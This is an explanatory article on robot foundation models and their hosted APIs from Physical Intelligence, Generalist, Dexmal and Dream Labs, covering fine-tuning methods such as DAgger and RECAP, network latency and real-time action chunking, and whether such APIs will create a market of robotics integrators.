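# The case that robot foundation model APIs will change the robotics industry

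## What a robot foundation model is and who uses one

A robot foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on recordings of many physical tasks, often from many kinds of robot, and meant as a starting point for new tasks. The idea comes from language AI, where one company trains a large model at great expense and many others build products on it. Two US startups, Physical Intelligence and Generalist, make such models, and both keep waitlists for outside companies that want to use them. Physical Intelligence gives access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use its model over a network.

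### Scripted motions and learned policies

Most factory robots have no such model. Engineers program an arm to make one weld or drop one item into a box, and the arm repeats that motion all day. Even this takes a lot of manual engineering, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), the launch post for the company's first model. Generalist traces the approach to the early 1960s and attributes its speed and reliability to precise machines in tightly controlled surroundings. If a clamp holds every part in exactly the same place, the arm does not need to see the parts.

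A two-armed robot can sometimes fold a shirt by following a script if someone lays the shirt flat in the same spot each time. The script closes the left gripper at a set point, lifts it, moves it across and opens it. But a shirt pulled from a heap of laundry can be crumpled in any number of ways, and the scripted gripper will mostly miss the fabric. Weave Robotics, a startup whose robots fold laundry for businesses around San Francisco, said in a post by Physical Intelligence (2026) that one corner slightly out of place can also spoil the finished fold, and that garments differ in size, fabric and shape. A programmer would need to write a separate branch for every case, and nobody can list them all.

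In robotics, a "policy" is whatever turns the robot's current situation into its next movement. A learned policy replaces the script of hand-written positions with a model that works out the movement from the camera image.

Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, is the easiest example to follow. Lee (2026) describes how it worked in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google's software sent the model a written instruction and a picture from the robot's camera, and the model returned seven numbers. Three specified the gripper's position, three specified its angle, and one specified how far to open or close it. The robot moved its arm a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated. A simple task could take dozens of rounds. Google called this kind of model, which turns images and a text instruction into robot movements, a vision-language-action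 model, or VLA.

Under the same scheme, the shirt-folding robot would need fourteen numbers per round, seven for each arm. If the left gripper misses the hem, the next picture shows the hem still on the table, and the model can output another attempt even though no programmer foresaw the miss. Whether that attempt is good depends on what the model learned in training. Moving inches at a time is far too slow for cloth, and π0 can send motor commands up to 50 times a second. Newer models usually output a short sequence of future movements at once, called an action chunk.

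RT-2 began as a model that Google had already trained on images and text, so it had knowledge that wasn't in its robot data. Its developers could ask it to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, even though she appeared nowhere in that data. For a robot handling a shirt, this kind of training teaches the model what a sleeve is, but very little about how to pinch cotton between two metal fingers.

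Some robot foundation models are not VLAs. A world action model learns how scenes change by predicting video, then uses this to choose actions. Generalist rejects both "VLA" and "world model" as labels for its work, and it trained about 99% of the parameters in its GEN-1 model from scratch instead of starting from a vision-language model. The difference matters less to customers than the labels suggest, because Generalist's models, like VLAs, take in video and language and output movements.

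### Teaching the robot to fold

The model learns how to pinch cotton from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot. Engineers call this steering teleoperation. For the shirt, an operator controls both arms remotely and folds one garment after another while a computer records the camera images and the arms' movements. Training then adjusts the model until, given one of those images, it outputs roughly what the operator did next.

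Collecting training data by steering robots is slow. Lee recounts that for RT-2, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had people steer them through more than 130,000 small tasks over 17 months. Developers of language models didn't have this problem because their training text was already on the web. Generalist avoids it by collecting most of its data from people who wear low-cost recording devices while they do ordinary manual work. The company trained the base version of GEN-1 without any robot data, then adapted it to a particular machine.

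That last step matters because robots differ in their embodiment, meaning their particular body, including its arms, grippers, cameras and controllers. A command that brings one robot's gripper to the collar may leave another's short of it if that robot has shorter forearms or a camera mounted somewhere else. Physical Intelligence tried to make a single model work on several bodies by training π0 on its own recordings from eight different robots and a public dataset from other laboratories. When it let outside users try the model on their own robots, Physical Intelligence (2025) told them that π0 "may or may not work for you".

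Adapting the model to a new body or a new job usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. The laundry that buys our two-armed robot would record demonstrations on its own arms, with its customers' clothes, and fine-tune the general model on them. In Physical Intelligence's experiments with π0, between 1 and 20 hours of recordings were enough for a variety of tasks. Twenty hours is half a working week for one operator, far less than Google's 17 months.

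In zero-shot use, the model performs a task without any training examples from that robot or task. A laundry could unpack a robot and type "fold the shirt", and the robot would fold it. Some companies use the term more loosely. Physical Intelligence's release notes for π0 also use it for tasks that were already in the model's original training data, such as taking toast out of a toaster. The strict sense is the one that matters to a buyer, because the buyer's task is probably not in any company's training data.

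One-shot learning lies between the two. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* presents it as the main novelty of the company's latest model. The user prompts the model with one recorded demonstration, a few seconds long, and the model attempts the task immediately, without any training. GEN-1.5 holds only 30 seconds of video and other input at a time, including the prompt, so demonstrations have to be short, and folding a whole shirt from one would be difficult.

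The laundry also has to get a model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If the weights are open, anyone may download them, fine-tune them and run the result on a computer beside the folding table. Physical Intelligence released π0 this way in February 2025, along with code for fine-tuning it, and added π0.5 that September. An open release can be incomplete, however. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the page from which many developers download the model, lists several components of the original π0.5 that Physical Intelligence did not publish, including the part that breaks a long job into subtasks.

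The alternative is hosted inference, in which the provider runs the model on its own servers and sends the outputs to the robot. RT-2 worked this way because it was too big for any computer Google's robots could carry. Physical Intelligence offers hosted inference as a service through its API and keeps the weights in-house.

### Who does what, and how factories bought automation before

A robotic shirt-folding system in a laundry needs hardware, a model, and someone to make the two do the job at that site. Three kinds of company supply these.

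The robot maker designs and sells the hardware. Elite Robots, for example, makes cobots (arms meant to work near people), and Generalist used Elite Robots' arms to collect data and test GEN-1. Elite Robots (2026) advertises a repeatability of 0.02 millimeters, meaning the arm can return to within that distance of the same point. This precision helps a great deal in scripted work but much less in handling a shirt, which lies in a different position each time.

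The integrator combines robot, software and site equipment into a system that does a customer's job. The model provider, the new role, trains a robot model and sells access to it. In the Interconnects newsletter article *A realistic path to robotic foundation models*, a visitor to Physical Intelligence described the company's ambition to be the OpenAI of robotics, with a system that other robotics companies build on through an API.

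Before there were model providers, a factory typically described the job to an integrator, who dealt with the robot maker. The integrator chose an arm, designed a gripper and fixtures to hold the parts, installed safety guards, wrote the program, and tested the whole cell until the customer accepted it. Any intelligence the system had was in that program, which was specific to that cell, so the integrator had to come back if the product changed.

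Engineering costs rise quickly for a job like handling the shirt. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes a large class of work in which the robot and its workspace stay much the same while the objects vary, such as groceries of different shapes or cables that bend differently every time. Each new application requires engineers to put together perception, grasping, motion planning and recovery. In the laundry, one piece of software would find the sleeves in the camera image, another would choose where to pinch, a third would plan paths on which the two arms do not collide, and a fourth would decide what to do about a dropped shirt. The engineers would have to tune all of it to one table under one set of lights. Generalist points out that even robots sold as "general-purpose", which could in principle do anything, first needed months of programming by an expert.

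Each application had its own engineering cost, which only a high-volume job that stayed the same for a long time could recover. This largely explains why robots weld while people still pack parcels. Ultra, a startup that puts robots into warehouses, says that packing online orders has "historically been impossible to automate".

A company could also have trained its own policy. It would then have needed its own controllers, data pipelines and model before it could start on the application, and Physical Intelligence adds that several of those pieces were open research problems. Physical Intelligence sells an alternative, so it has an incentive to exaggerate the difficulty, but Lorica's account of the engineering is much the same. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced the API, concedes that even with a model, a deployer still has to find the right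 use case and build the right hardware, and that a field such as warehouse automation "requires an entire company".

In practice the three roles overlap. Weave and Ultra both build their own robots and deploy them at customers' sites, so each is both a robot maker and an integrator. They get the model from Physical Intelligence. Almond, another early user of the API, builds a two-armed robot called Axol for other developers and is closer to a pure robot maker. A company that builds the robot, the model and the finished application is usually called vertically integrated. Tesla, with its humanoid robot Optimus, is the best-known firm taking this approach.

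### Physical Intelligence and Generalist

Physical Intelligence and Generalist both started in 2024 and grew out of the work at Google that produced RT-2. Physical Intelligence was founded by academics from Stanford and Berkeley and former Google DeepMind researchers, including Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2. Generalist's founder, Pete Florence, also worked on RT-2. Its founding team included Andy Zeng, the chief scientist, and Andrew Barry, the chief technology officer, who came from the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026).

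Physical Intelligence and Generalist have since released models at a similar pace, but they built them differently. Physical Intelligence started π0 from a vision-language model and added robot data. Generalist relied on a large volume of physical recordings. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the size of the company's first dataset as 270,000 hours.

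| Date | Company | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Physical Intelligence | π0 | The company's first general model, for several kinds of robot |
| April 2025 | Physical Intelligence | π0.5 | Aimed at kitchens and bedrooms that the robot had not seen before |
| November 2025 | Generalist | GEN-0 | Training on physical recordings at large scale |
| November 2025 | Physical Intelligence | π*0.6 | Further training through reinforcement learning, from the robot's own experience |
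| April 2026 | Generalist | GEN-1 | More than half a million hours of recordings |
| April 2026 | Physical Intelligence | π0.7 | A "steerable" model, in the company's word |
| August 2026 | Generalist | GEN-1.5 | Takes a recorded demonstration as a prompt |

Investors value the two very differently. Generalist raised $400 million in June 2026, in a round led by Radical Ventures with Nvidia among the backers. The round valued the company at $2 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). It brought Generalist's total funding to more than half a billion dollars, according to the company's *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*.

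In late October 2026, Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion at its previous round earlier that year. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The same sources said that the API beta had increased investors' interest, although the company had no revenue yet. Skild AI, a third model developer, said in September that its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year. Jeff Bezos has invested in both Physical Intelligence and Generalist.

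## The October 2026 argument and the two waitlists behind it

On October 27, 2026, the newsletter Understanding Robots published a post about the waitlists that two startups, Physical Intelligence and Generalist, have opened to other companies. Its thesis is that the waitlists matter more than they first appear to, because they move robotics toward a market of model providers and integrators. Whether they do depends on what the startups have made available and on assumptions about who can do which part of the work.

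### What the companies opened

Physical Intelligence opened the beta of its API on October 13. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune one of Physical Intelligence's models on computers the company manages, and run the fine-tuned model through hosted inference. Companies that want access join a waitlist, which Physical Intelligence advertises on its home page.

Physical Intelligence had already given away two models, π0 and π0.5, but it says adapting them still takes machine-learning infrastructure, computing power and complicated data pipelines, each of which is difficult in its own right. Customers who use the API get all of these from the company, along with a newer model that it says needs less data for fine-tuning and has performed better for its partners. The company plans to keep adding its latest models. The laundry with the two-armed robot could then get a better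 model from time to time without hiring anyone to train it, although someone would have to check after each change that the robot still folded shirts properly.

Before the beta, Physical Intelligence's staff collaborated closely with six outside companies. One of them, Actor, runs an autonomous wheel loader in Utah, with nobody in the cab, that scoops material into a dump truck. Physical Intelligence then gave other companies early access to the API to find out whether they could improve their robots on their own. It names fourteen of these and also lists a hackathon. Most of the applications it shows ran on cloud-hosted inference, at sites from Japan to Switzerland, and some users had trouble with network connections.

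Physical Intelligence says it opened its models partly because of the range of jobs that robots could do. It argues that the companies taking on those jobs would not get far if each had to solve physical intelligence from scratch. It had made a similar point in February, less than eight months before it opened the beta, by comparing robotics with software. Someone who wants to build an app that understands language can call an existing model. "Robotics is not like this, yet," the company wrote.

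The other reason is self-interest. The more people use its models, the more Physical Intelligence learns about what they can and can't do in real applications, and it expects this to make the next generation more broadly applicable. Interconnects had earlier said that a robotic foundation model company could succeed either by getting its own robots into the world or by funding other people's robotics work in exchange for their data. An API is a cheaper version of the second approach, since customers do the robotics work at their own expense and may eventually pay for access. However, Physical Intelligence says it gains an understanding of where its models succeed and fail, which is less than a right to train on everything customers upload.

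Generalist, which keeps the other waitlist, also wants to supply the model for other companies' machines. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, contrasts Generalist with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, and says Generalist aims to build one underlying intelligence for robots of many shapes. If Generalist's customers get the one-shot prompting of GEN-1.5, some of them may be able to skip fine-tuning. They wouldn't need to steer a robot for the demonstration, because a person can record it with a pair of simple handheld grippers. GeekPark also describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with that instead. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

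This would save an integrator a lot of money, because a few seconds of demonstration cost almost nothing. But Generalist itself compares the prompt to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. A laundry whose garments are unlike anything in the training data would probably still have to record demonstrations and fine-tune.

### The argument in four premises

The premises below are a reconstruction of the reasoning that the October thesis needs.

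1. Outside companies can adapt the model to their own jobs without the provider's engineers.
2. One model carries over to many different robots.
3. The work that remains once a company has the model suits separate integrators.
4. Hosted models stay better value than the alternatives.

If all four are true, a few model providers will sell to many integrators, who will sell finished systems to laundries, farms and factories. The waitlists would then matter because they change who can start a robotics business. A team that knows a lot about commercial kitchens but little about training neural networks could enter the market, which was hardly possible when every company needed its own policy.

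If customers can't adapt the model themselves, the provider is in effect an integrator, with a consulting business rather than a product. If each new customer needed two of the provider's engineers for three months, for example, a team of fifty could take on only a hundred customers a year. The early-access trial is the best evidence that customers can manage alone. After four days of iterating with the API, Almond had a model that removes rough edges from spacers, small parts that go into its Axol robot. This is encouraging, but Almond already builds robots, so it doesn't show that less experienced customers could do the same. Ultra, another of the fourteen, was also one of the six companies that Physical Intelligence had worked with closely, so its progress is not a clean test of what a newcomer can do.

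The premise would be false if typical customers could get their robots to work most of the time but needed the provider's researchers to make them work the rest of the time. Demonstration videos would not show whether this happens. A provider could settle the question by publishing the share of customers who reach daily operation without its help.

A shared model is affordable when it works on many kinds of robots, because more customers can split the cost of training it. If a base model costs $50 million to train and has a thousand customers, each one's share is $50,000, less than a year's pay for one engineer who could attempt the job in-house. If the model works on only one kind of arm and ten companies use that arm, each has to cover $5 million, and most will look for an alternative.

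Physical Intelligence's partners use its models for both a wheel loader and a pair of robot arms, which is impressive because the machines have little in common mechanically. However, each customer fine-tunes its own copy, and enough fine-tuning can get a model to do a job that its original training barely helped with. The relevant measure is how much less data a customer needs when it starts from the shared model. If the difference is small for an unfamiliar robot, the premise fails, and each type of hardware will end up with its own model, perhaps from its own manufacturer.

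The third premise is that the integrator is well placed to fix problems because it has the robot, the site and the customer. Physical Intelligence found that its partners' difficulties varied from task to task. One robot encountered an inside-out garment, another had an ingredient that kept falling out of the scoop, and in a third case a manufacturing part landed in the wrong position. The partners usually responded by collecting more demonstrations, retraining, testing on the robot and using the failures to choose what to record next. An integrator can do all of this, and it can also change the equipment, which a model provider connected only over a network can't do. If the ingredient keeps falling out, for example, a deeper scoop may cost less than another day of demonstrations.

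But the same example can support vertical integration. Sometimes the best fix will involve changing the gripper, the camera position and the base model's training together. An integrator that rents its model can alter the hardware and add data, but it can't redesign the pretraining. If many failures are like that, companies that build everything themselves will improve faster and take customers from the integrators. The premise would also be false if the remaining work were so slight that robot makers or customers could do it in an afternoon. Model providers would still exist, but integrators would have little to charge for.

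Value for money is the premise that later events could most easily undermine, because it includes the word "stay". A customer will pay for a hosted model as long as the price is lower than the cost of running a free one itself, plus whatever the difference in quality is worth to it. Both amounts can shrink. Runway promised in *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) to release an open-weight world action model in the coming months. General-purpose language models are another possible substitute, and they held the first two places in the robot-control index used in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published four weeks after the October post. Understanding Robots had itself raised that possibility on October 1, when Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) found GPT-6 Astra surprisingly capable but far too slow for most robotics tasks. If either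 alternative becomes good enough and cheap enough, integrators could prosper while specialized model providers struggle to charge for their models.

### Whether a waitlist is evidence of a market

Joining a waitlist is free, so a company can sign up out of curiosity, to see what its competitors will be using, or because it owns a robot and hasn't decided what to do with it. Even a very long list would not show how many robots run on the model each day, how much their owners pay, or how often the robots fail. A skeptic can therefore deny that there is a market while accepting that many companies are interested.

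The skeptic's point about revenue is well supported, since Physical Intelligence reportedly still had none in late October. Treating its high valuation as confirmation that the market will exist would be circular, because the API beta is part of what interested the investors. They are betting on that market with much the same evidence as everyone else.

Usage is harder to dismiss than names on a waitlist. Actor's loader was working in a commercial deployment, and Almond was making parts that it needs. Neither example shows how reliable the robots are, however, and short clips are bad evidence of reliability. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demo video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Editing can also make a robot look faster than it is. Physical Intelligence does label its clips, and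 the one of Actor's loader plays at twice normal speed. A buyer would want to know how many trucks the loader fills before a person has to step in.

Some companies do publish success rates. According to 华尔街见闻, GEN-1 raised Generalist's average on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%. At a 1% failure rate, a robot that folds thirty shirts an hour would spoil one about every three hours, and somebody would have to be there to notice. These were also the developer's tasks, so a customer's figures from its own site would be more useful.

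The APIs could help outsiders evaluate robot models even if they bring in little money. Newman complained in September that robotics had nothing like ChatGPT, which outsiders could try and judge for themselves. A company with API access can run a task a thousand times and count the failures, and it has no reason to favor the provider. But the tester needs a robot and has to record demonstrations first, so most people can't experiment casually. And as long as there is a waitlist, the provider decides who gets access.

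Part of the objection was out of date before the October post appeared. On October 19 Dream Labs opened a paid API to everyone, so a company that wanted to build on a robot model no longer had to wait for an invitation. An open, paid service can produce evidence that a waitlist can't, since customers who keep paying presumably get something worth the money. That evidence takes time, though. A new API shows that one company is willing to sell, but the skeptic had asked about buyers. Customers moving from a trial to a second year, or adding robots without asking the provider for staff, would be more convincing.

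GeekPark took up a similar question on November 4, whether robotics has reached its "API moment". In August, writing about Generalist's new model, it had used a different milestone and described physical AI as close to its GPT-3 moment, after OpenAI's 2020 language model. The August comparison concerns ability, since GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from examples in its prompt. According to 华尔街见闻, GPT-3 averaged about 45% accuracy with one example and about 65% with around a hundred. Developers could build on that because a person usually read the output and could ignore a bad answer. A 65% success rate is a bigger problem for a robot because its failures have physical results, such as shirts left on the floor.

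An API moment would require a model that other companies can use, and a model can be a scientific breakthrough well before it reaches that point. The November article also favors one Chinese vendor, so its support for the October thesis is less independent than it may look. But it shows that the idea of selling robot models through an API had reached China's technology press within weeks of the US launches.

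## How a robot is trained and run through a hosted model

The case for a market of integrators assumes that outside companies can adapt a robot model without help from the engineers who built it. A hosted service does part of that work and leaves the rest to the customer. It also adds a difficulty, because the computer that chooses the robot's movements may be hundreds of miles away.

### The loop in the Pi API

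The laundry first records demonstrations on its own robot arms, then uploads them to Physical Intelligence and starts a fine-tuning job there. The robot sends its camera images to the fine-tuned model through a hosted gateway, which is a network address, and receives movement commands back. Staff test the robot on real garments and use its failures to choose what to record for the next round.

*DM05* (2026), the page for a downloadable robot model from the Chinese developer Dexmal, lists three things in a request sent over the network: the instruction in words, the robot's current state as a row of numbers, and an image from each camera. The model replies with a list of future movements. In the public demo *DM0.5*, the model takes three camera views and returns 50 movements for a two-armed robot. Each movement has six joint targets and a gripper command for each arm, or 14 numbers, so one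 reply contains 700 numbers. The state and the images have to arrive in the same order as in training. If the laundry's software swapped the two wrist cameras, the model would treat the left gripper's view as the right gripper's, and the arms would probably miss the cloth.

Hosting saves the customer most on fine-tuning. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that one fine-tuning run of π0.5 took about 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100s, which are expensive data-center processors. The fine-tuned model ran on a single RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming graphics card. A laundry that did its own training would have to rent the H100s for a day at a time and find someone who could keep the job running.

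The customer still supplies everything at the site, including the arms, the cameras, a rig for steering the robot, and controllers that turn joint targets into motor currents. It also needs a local program that sends the images, plays back the movements and stops the arms in an emergency. Some customers may have to rebuild part of the robot. Dexmal publishes a guide to modifying two existing robots, including their cameras, for its model.

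Knowing what to record next is harder to get from a hosted service. If the robot spoils one shirt in ten, it may be grasping a sleeve too far in, or a new lamp may be casting a shadow, and each problem calls for different recordings. Li (2026), in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？*, GeekPark's November article on the "API moment", argues that telling a developer to collect more data isn't enough. The developer has to find the step where the robot gets stuck, decide whether to start new demonstrations from the failed position, and work out how the next test will confirm an improvement. Li guesses that only about a thousand people in China can make real use of the open-source tools for this kind of training. Hosting gives many more people access to the tools, but not the experience to use them well. Dexmal tries to help with a written guide to collecting data.

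### Almond's four days

Almond repeated this loop for four days before its robot, Axol, could remove the rough edges from spacers. The company wants Axols to eventually build other Axols. Physical Intelligence published a clip that runs at normal speed, so viewers can at least judge the pace of the work shown.

Physical Intelligence does not give the success rate, the hours of demonstrations or the number of spacers per hour, so it is unclear how well the robot worked after the four days. If Axol spoils one spacer in a hundred, Almond can leave it running and inspect the output. If a person has to step in at every fifth spacer, the project is a promising experiment, but Almond would probably do better to deburr by hand. A buyer would also want to know whether the four days included building a holder for the parts, and how often Almond asked Physical Intelligence for advice.

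There were probably only a few rounds. If each training run took a day, as it did for Black and colleagues, there was time for three or four, although the API may well train faster. A few days is very quick for a job that a robot had never done, compared with the months of expert programming that Generalist describes for older robots. Spacers are also a low-risk part to start with, since dropping one matters little.

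*The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026), a blog post about a podcast interview with Physical Intelligence's co-founder Quan Vuong, reports a similar case at Weave, which it says had a laundry-folding system ready to deploy in two weeks. But Weave worked closely with Physical Intelligence's staff, so its case shows how fast the model can adapt with expert help. Almond's case is better evidence that a customer can manage alone, although Almond already builds robots.

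### Dream API and Dexmal's service

With Dream API, the customer connects a robot and runs the model first, without demonstrations, and pays for fine-tuning, a separate service, only if the results are poor. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) condenses the customer's code to a few lines that supply an access key, specify the model, send an observation and request an action. The service covers two-armed robots whose grippers have parallel jaws. The model's performance on robots it has never controlled varies a good deal from one robot to another.

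This would let the laundry find out in an afternoon whether the model did anything sensible with its shirts, before paying an operator to record any folds. Dream Labs shows the model folding shirts in clips that play at several times normal speed. But if the robot stopped halfway through a fold, the laundry would need training data, and would go through much the same loop as Physical Intelligence's customers.

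Dexmal focused on that later stage. It opened its service in July 2026 and upgraded it on November 3. Customers can now choose among three kinds of further training, which Li illustrates with a team that wants a robot to pick up mixed parcels and place them on a conveyor.

The team starts with demonstrations, as it would on the Pi API. It records its robot handling parcels, uploads the recordings and trains a first version. A good operator rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. A small slip puts the robot in a position it has no data for, where it is likely to slip again.

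Errors add up quickly when a robot can't recover from them. Suppose it slips with probability ε at each step and never recovers. If slips are rare, the expected number of bad steps in a task of T steps is about εT²/2, because each slip ruins every step after it. If the robot recovered at once, the expected number would be εT. At one slip per thousand steps, a 100-step task would average about 5 bad steps without recovery and 0.1 with it.

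DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, supplies the missing examples. The learned policy runs and makes mistakes, an expert provides the right action for the situations that result, and the developer adds these examples to the existing data and retrains. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the method and tested it on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. With a robot, a person usually watches and takes over when something is going wrong. If the gripper closes beside a parcel, the operator moves the gripper back, picks up the parcel and finishes the job, and the developer uses the recording of that correction in the next round of training.

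Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π*0.6* that taking over to correct a robot disrupts its work, that even expert operators are inconsistent, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. With their method, RECAP, the robot also learns from attempts in which nobody intervened, including failures.

RECAP is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores as well as from examples to copy. After each attempt, a person marks whether it succeeded. Each step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. A second model, the value function, learns from these records to estimate how many steps remain until success. RECAP then scores a stretch of movement by its advantage, which is the points from the stretch, plus the estimated value after it, minus the estimated value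 before it.

Suppose the value function estimates that a half-folded shirt needs another 1,000 steps, a value of −1,000. The robot works for 50 steps, and the new estimate is 900 more steps. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, so the robot did better than expected. If it had dropped a sleeve and the new estimate were 1,100, the advantage would be −150. RECAP labels movements whose advantage is above a chosen threshold as positive and the others as negative, except that it labels every human correction as positive. The robot's model trains on all the movements with their labels. When the robot is in use, the model is given the positive label, which makes it more likely to produce the kind of movement that went well before.

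On some of Physical Intelligence's hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Amin and colleagues measured the mixed-laundry task on button-up shirts, with a generous limit of 500 seconds per shirt. The team that invented RECAP also ran the robots.

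Dexmal now offers RECAP to customers who had no part in inventing it, which is closer to what a market of integrators would need. According to Li, Dexmal has reached 100% success in some on-site tests of single actions after training for the specific robot and location. A single action is only a small part of a job, and the result depends heavily on the training. In August, Dexmal led the RoboDojo-Sim leaderboard, which measures performance in simulation, with an average success rate of about 19%.

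DAgger and RECAP lower the skill a customer needs. A worker who can steer the robot and tell a good fold from a bad one can supply most of the data. But somebody still has to choose between the methods and notice when more data has stopped helping. The published cases don't show whether an ordinary laundry or warehouse has anyone who can do that.

### How a distant server steers a moving arm

With a hosted model, the robot doesn't need a powerful onboard computer. This matters most for mobile robots, where, as Li notes, extra computing drains the battery, produces heat and adds to the price. The drawback is delay, measured from when the cameras take a picture to when the resulting movements reach the robot's controller. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) includes both network time and the model's computing time in this delay.

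Engineers count this delay in control steps:

d = round-trip time ÷ length of one step

If a robot takes 50 steps a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds, so a round trip of 200 milliseconds makes d equal to 10. By the time the new movements arrive, the robot has taken ten steps that they could not affect.

Computing can take more of this time than the network does. In Black and colleagues' setup, where the robot and server were on the same wired local network, the model took about 97 milliseconds and the network took between 7 and 21. World action models, which predict video as well as movements, can be slower. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), by the team that later founded Dream Labs, reports about seven action chunks a second after a 38-fold speed-up. Before the speed-up, a single chunk would have taken more than five seconds.

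Without action chunks, a delay of this length would be unworkable. π0.5 outputs 50 movements at a time, enough for one second. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out the first 25, stops, sends a new picture and waits for the reply. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, it moves for half a second and then stands still for a fifth of a second, so it is idle nearly 30% of the time. The pauses also change the task. For example, a shirt swinging from the gripper hangs still after a pause. The operator who recorded the demonstrations didn't stop more than once a second, so the model has little training data for a robot that moves this way.

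The robot could request the next chunk before it finishes the current one. This removes the pause but can make the arm jerk. Suppose the current chunk takes the gripper over a pile of folded shirts, and the next one, computed from a later picture, takes it around the side. Either route works, but switching between them halfway makes the arm lurch. Averaging them is no better, because the middle route may run into the pile.

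Physical Intelligence published a solution, real-time chunking, in June 2025. If the delay is ten steps, the robot will carry out the next ten movements of the old chunk before the new one arrives. The algorithm therefore fixes those ten movements as the start of the new chunk, and the model generates the rest to fit them, much as photo software fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings.

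In this example, the old chunk also has 15 later movements that the robot hasn't reached and that may still change. Each influences the new chunk less than the one before. If the fixed movements have a weight of 1, the eleventh movement has a weight of about 0.85, the eighteenth about 0.19 and the twenty-fifth almost nothing. The last 25 movements of the new chunk are entirely new. If the latest picture shows that the pile of shirts has toppled, the arm can still change course, but only gradually.

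Real-time chunking works on existing models without retraining. π0.5 makes a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them over five rounds, and real-time chunking adds a correction in each round that pulls the result toward the old movements. The corrections raise the computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. The robot has to carry out at least d movements between requests and have another d ready to cover the wait, so the delay d can't be more than half a chunk, or 500 milliseconds for a one-second chunk.

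Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking in a simulator, on 12 tasks involving motions such as throwing, catching and balancing. It performed better under delay than the alternatives, and the gap widened as the delay increased. They then ran π0.5 on two-armed robots for 480 episodes, or 28 hours of robot time. The six tasks included striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable and folding a shirt. They compared real-time chunking with waiting for each chunk and with two versions of averaging, at the system's normal delay and with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds.

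Real-time chunking completed as much work per minute with the extra delay as without it, while the robots that waited for each chunk got steadily slower as the delay increased. With either amount of extra delay, averaging made the arms shake hard enough to trigger their safety stops. The most useful result for a customer is that real-time chunking finished tasks sooner even when the researchers excluded the pauses, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes. The advantage was large in lighting the candle, where the robot got only one try.

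The server in these tests was in the same building as the robots, and the extra delay was artificial. The delay over a real connection is less regular. But by April 2026, Physical Intelligence was running almost all of its robot evaluations, including coffee making and laundry, from a data center, according to Vuong in *The Cloud Ate the Robot*.

Irregular delay may be less of a problem than long delay. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) simulated both. When the delay varied around the same typical value, performance held up because each robot had a queue of movements to carry out while it waited for a late reply. When the typical delay rose from 25 to 500 milliseconds in each direction, the system got less done and the robots ran out of movements more often. A provider with customers from Japan to Switzerland would therefore benefit from running servers in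 several regions.

### Fast reactions and lost connections

Real-time chunking makes the robot move smoothly, but the robot still reacts late. With the settings above, it sends a picture every 25 steps and gets the reply ten steps later. It can respond within 0.2 seconds if something goes wrong just before a picture, but the response takes 0.7 seconds if the problem comes just after one. An egg that slips from the gripper falls about 20 centimeters in 0.2 seconds, and in 0.7 seconds it has hit the floor. The delay matters less when folding clothes, since a dropped sleeve stays on the table until the robot tries again.

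Some policies can't tolerate even a tenth of a second of delay. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small policy that ran on a computer beside the robot, with about 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting. When the researchers raised the computing time to 60 milliseconds, the robot became jittery and did substantially worse. π0.5 needs 76 milliseconds before any network delay. However, the small policy wasn't trained to handle delays, so such training may fix part of the problem.

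*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes CloudEdgeVLA, a system trained to handle delay. A large model in the cloud sends a summary of the task, and a small model on the robot combines the latest summary with the current camera image to choose the movement, so the robot never waits for the cloud. In training, the cloud model sometimes got an old image while the small model got the current one, and the system still had to output the correct movement for the present moment.

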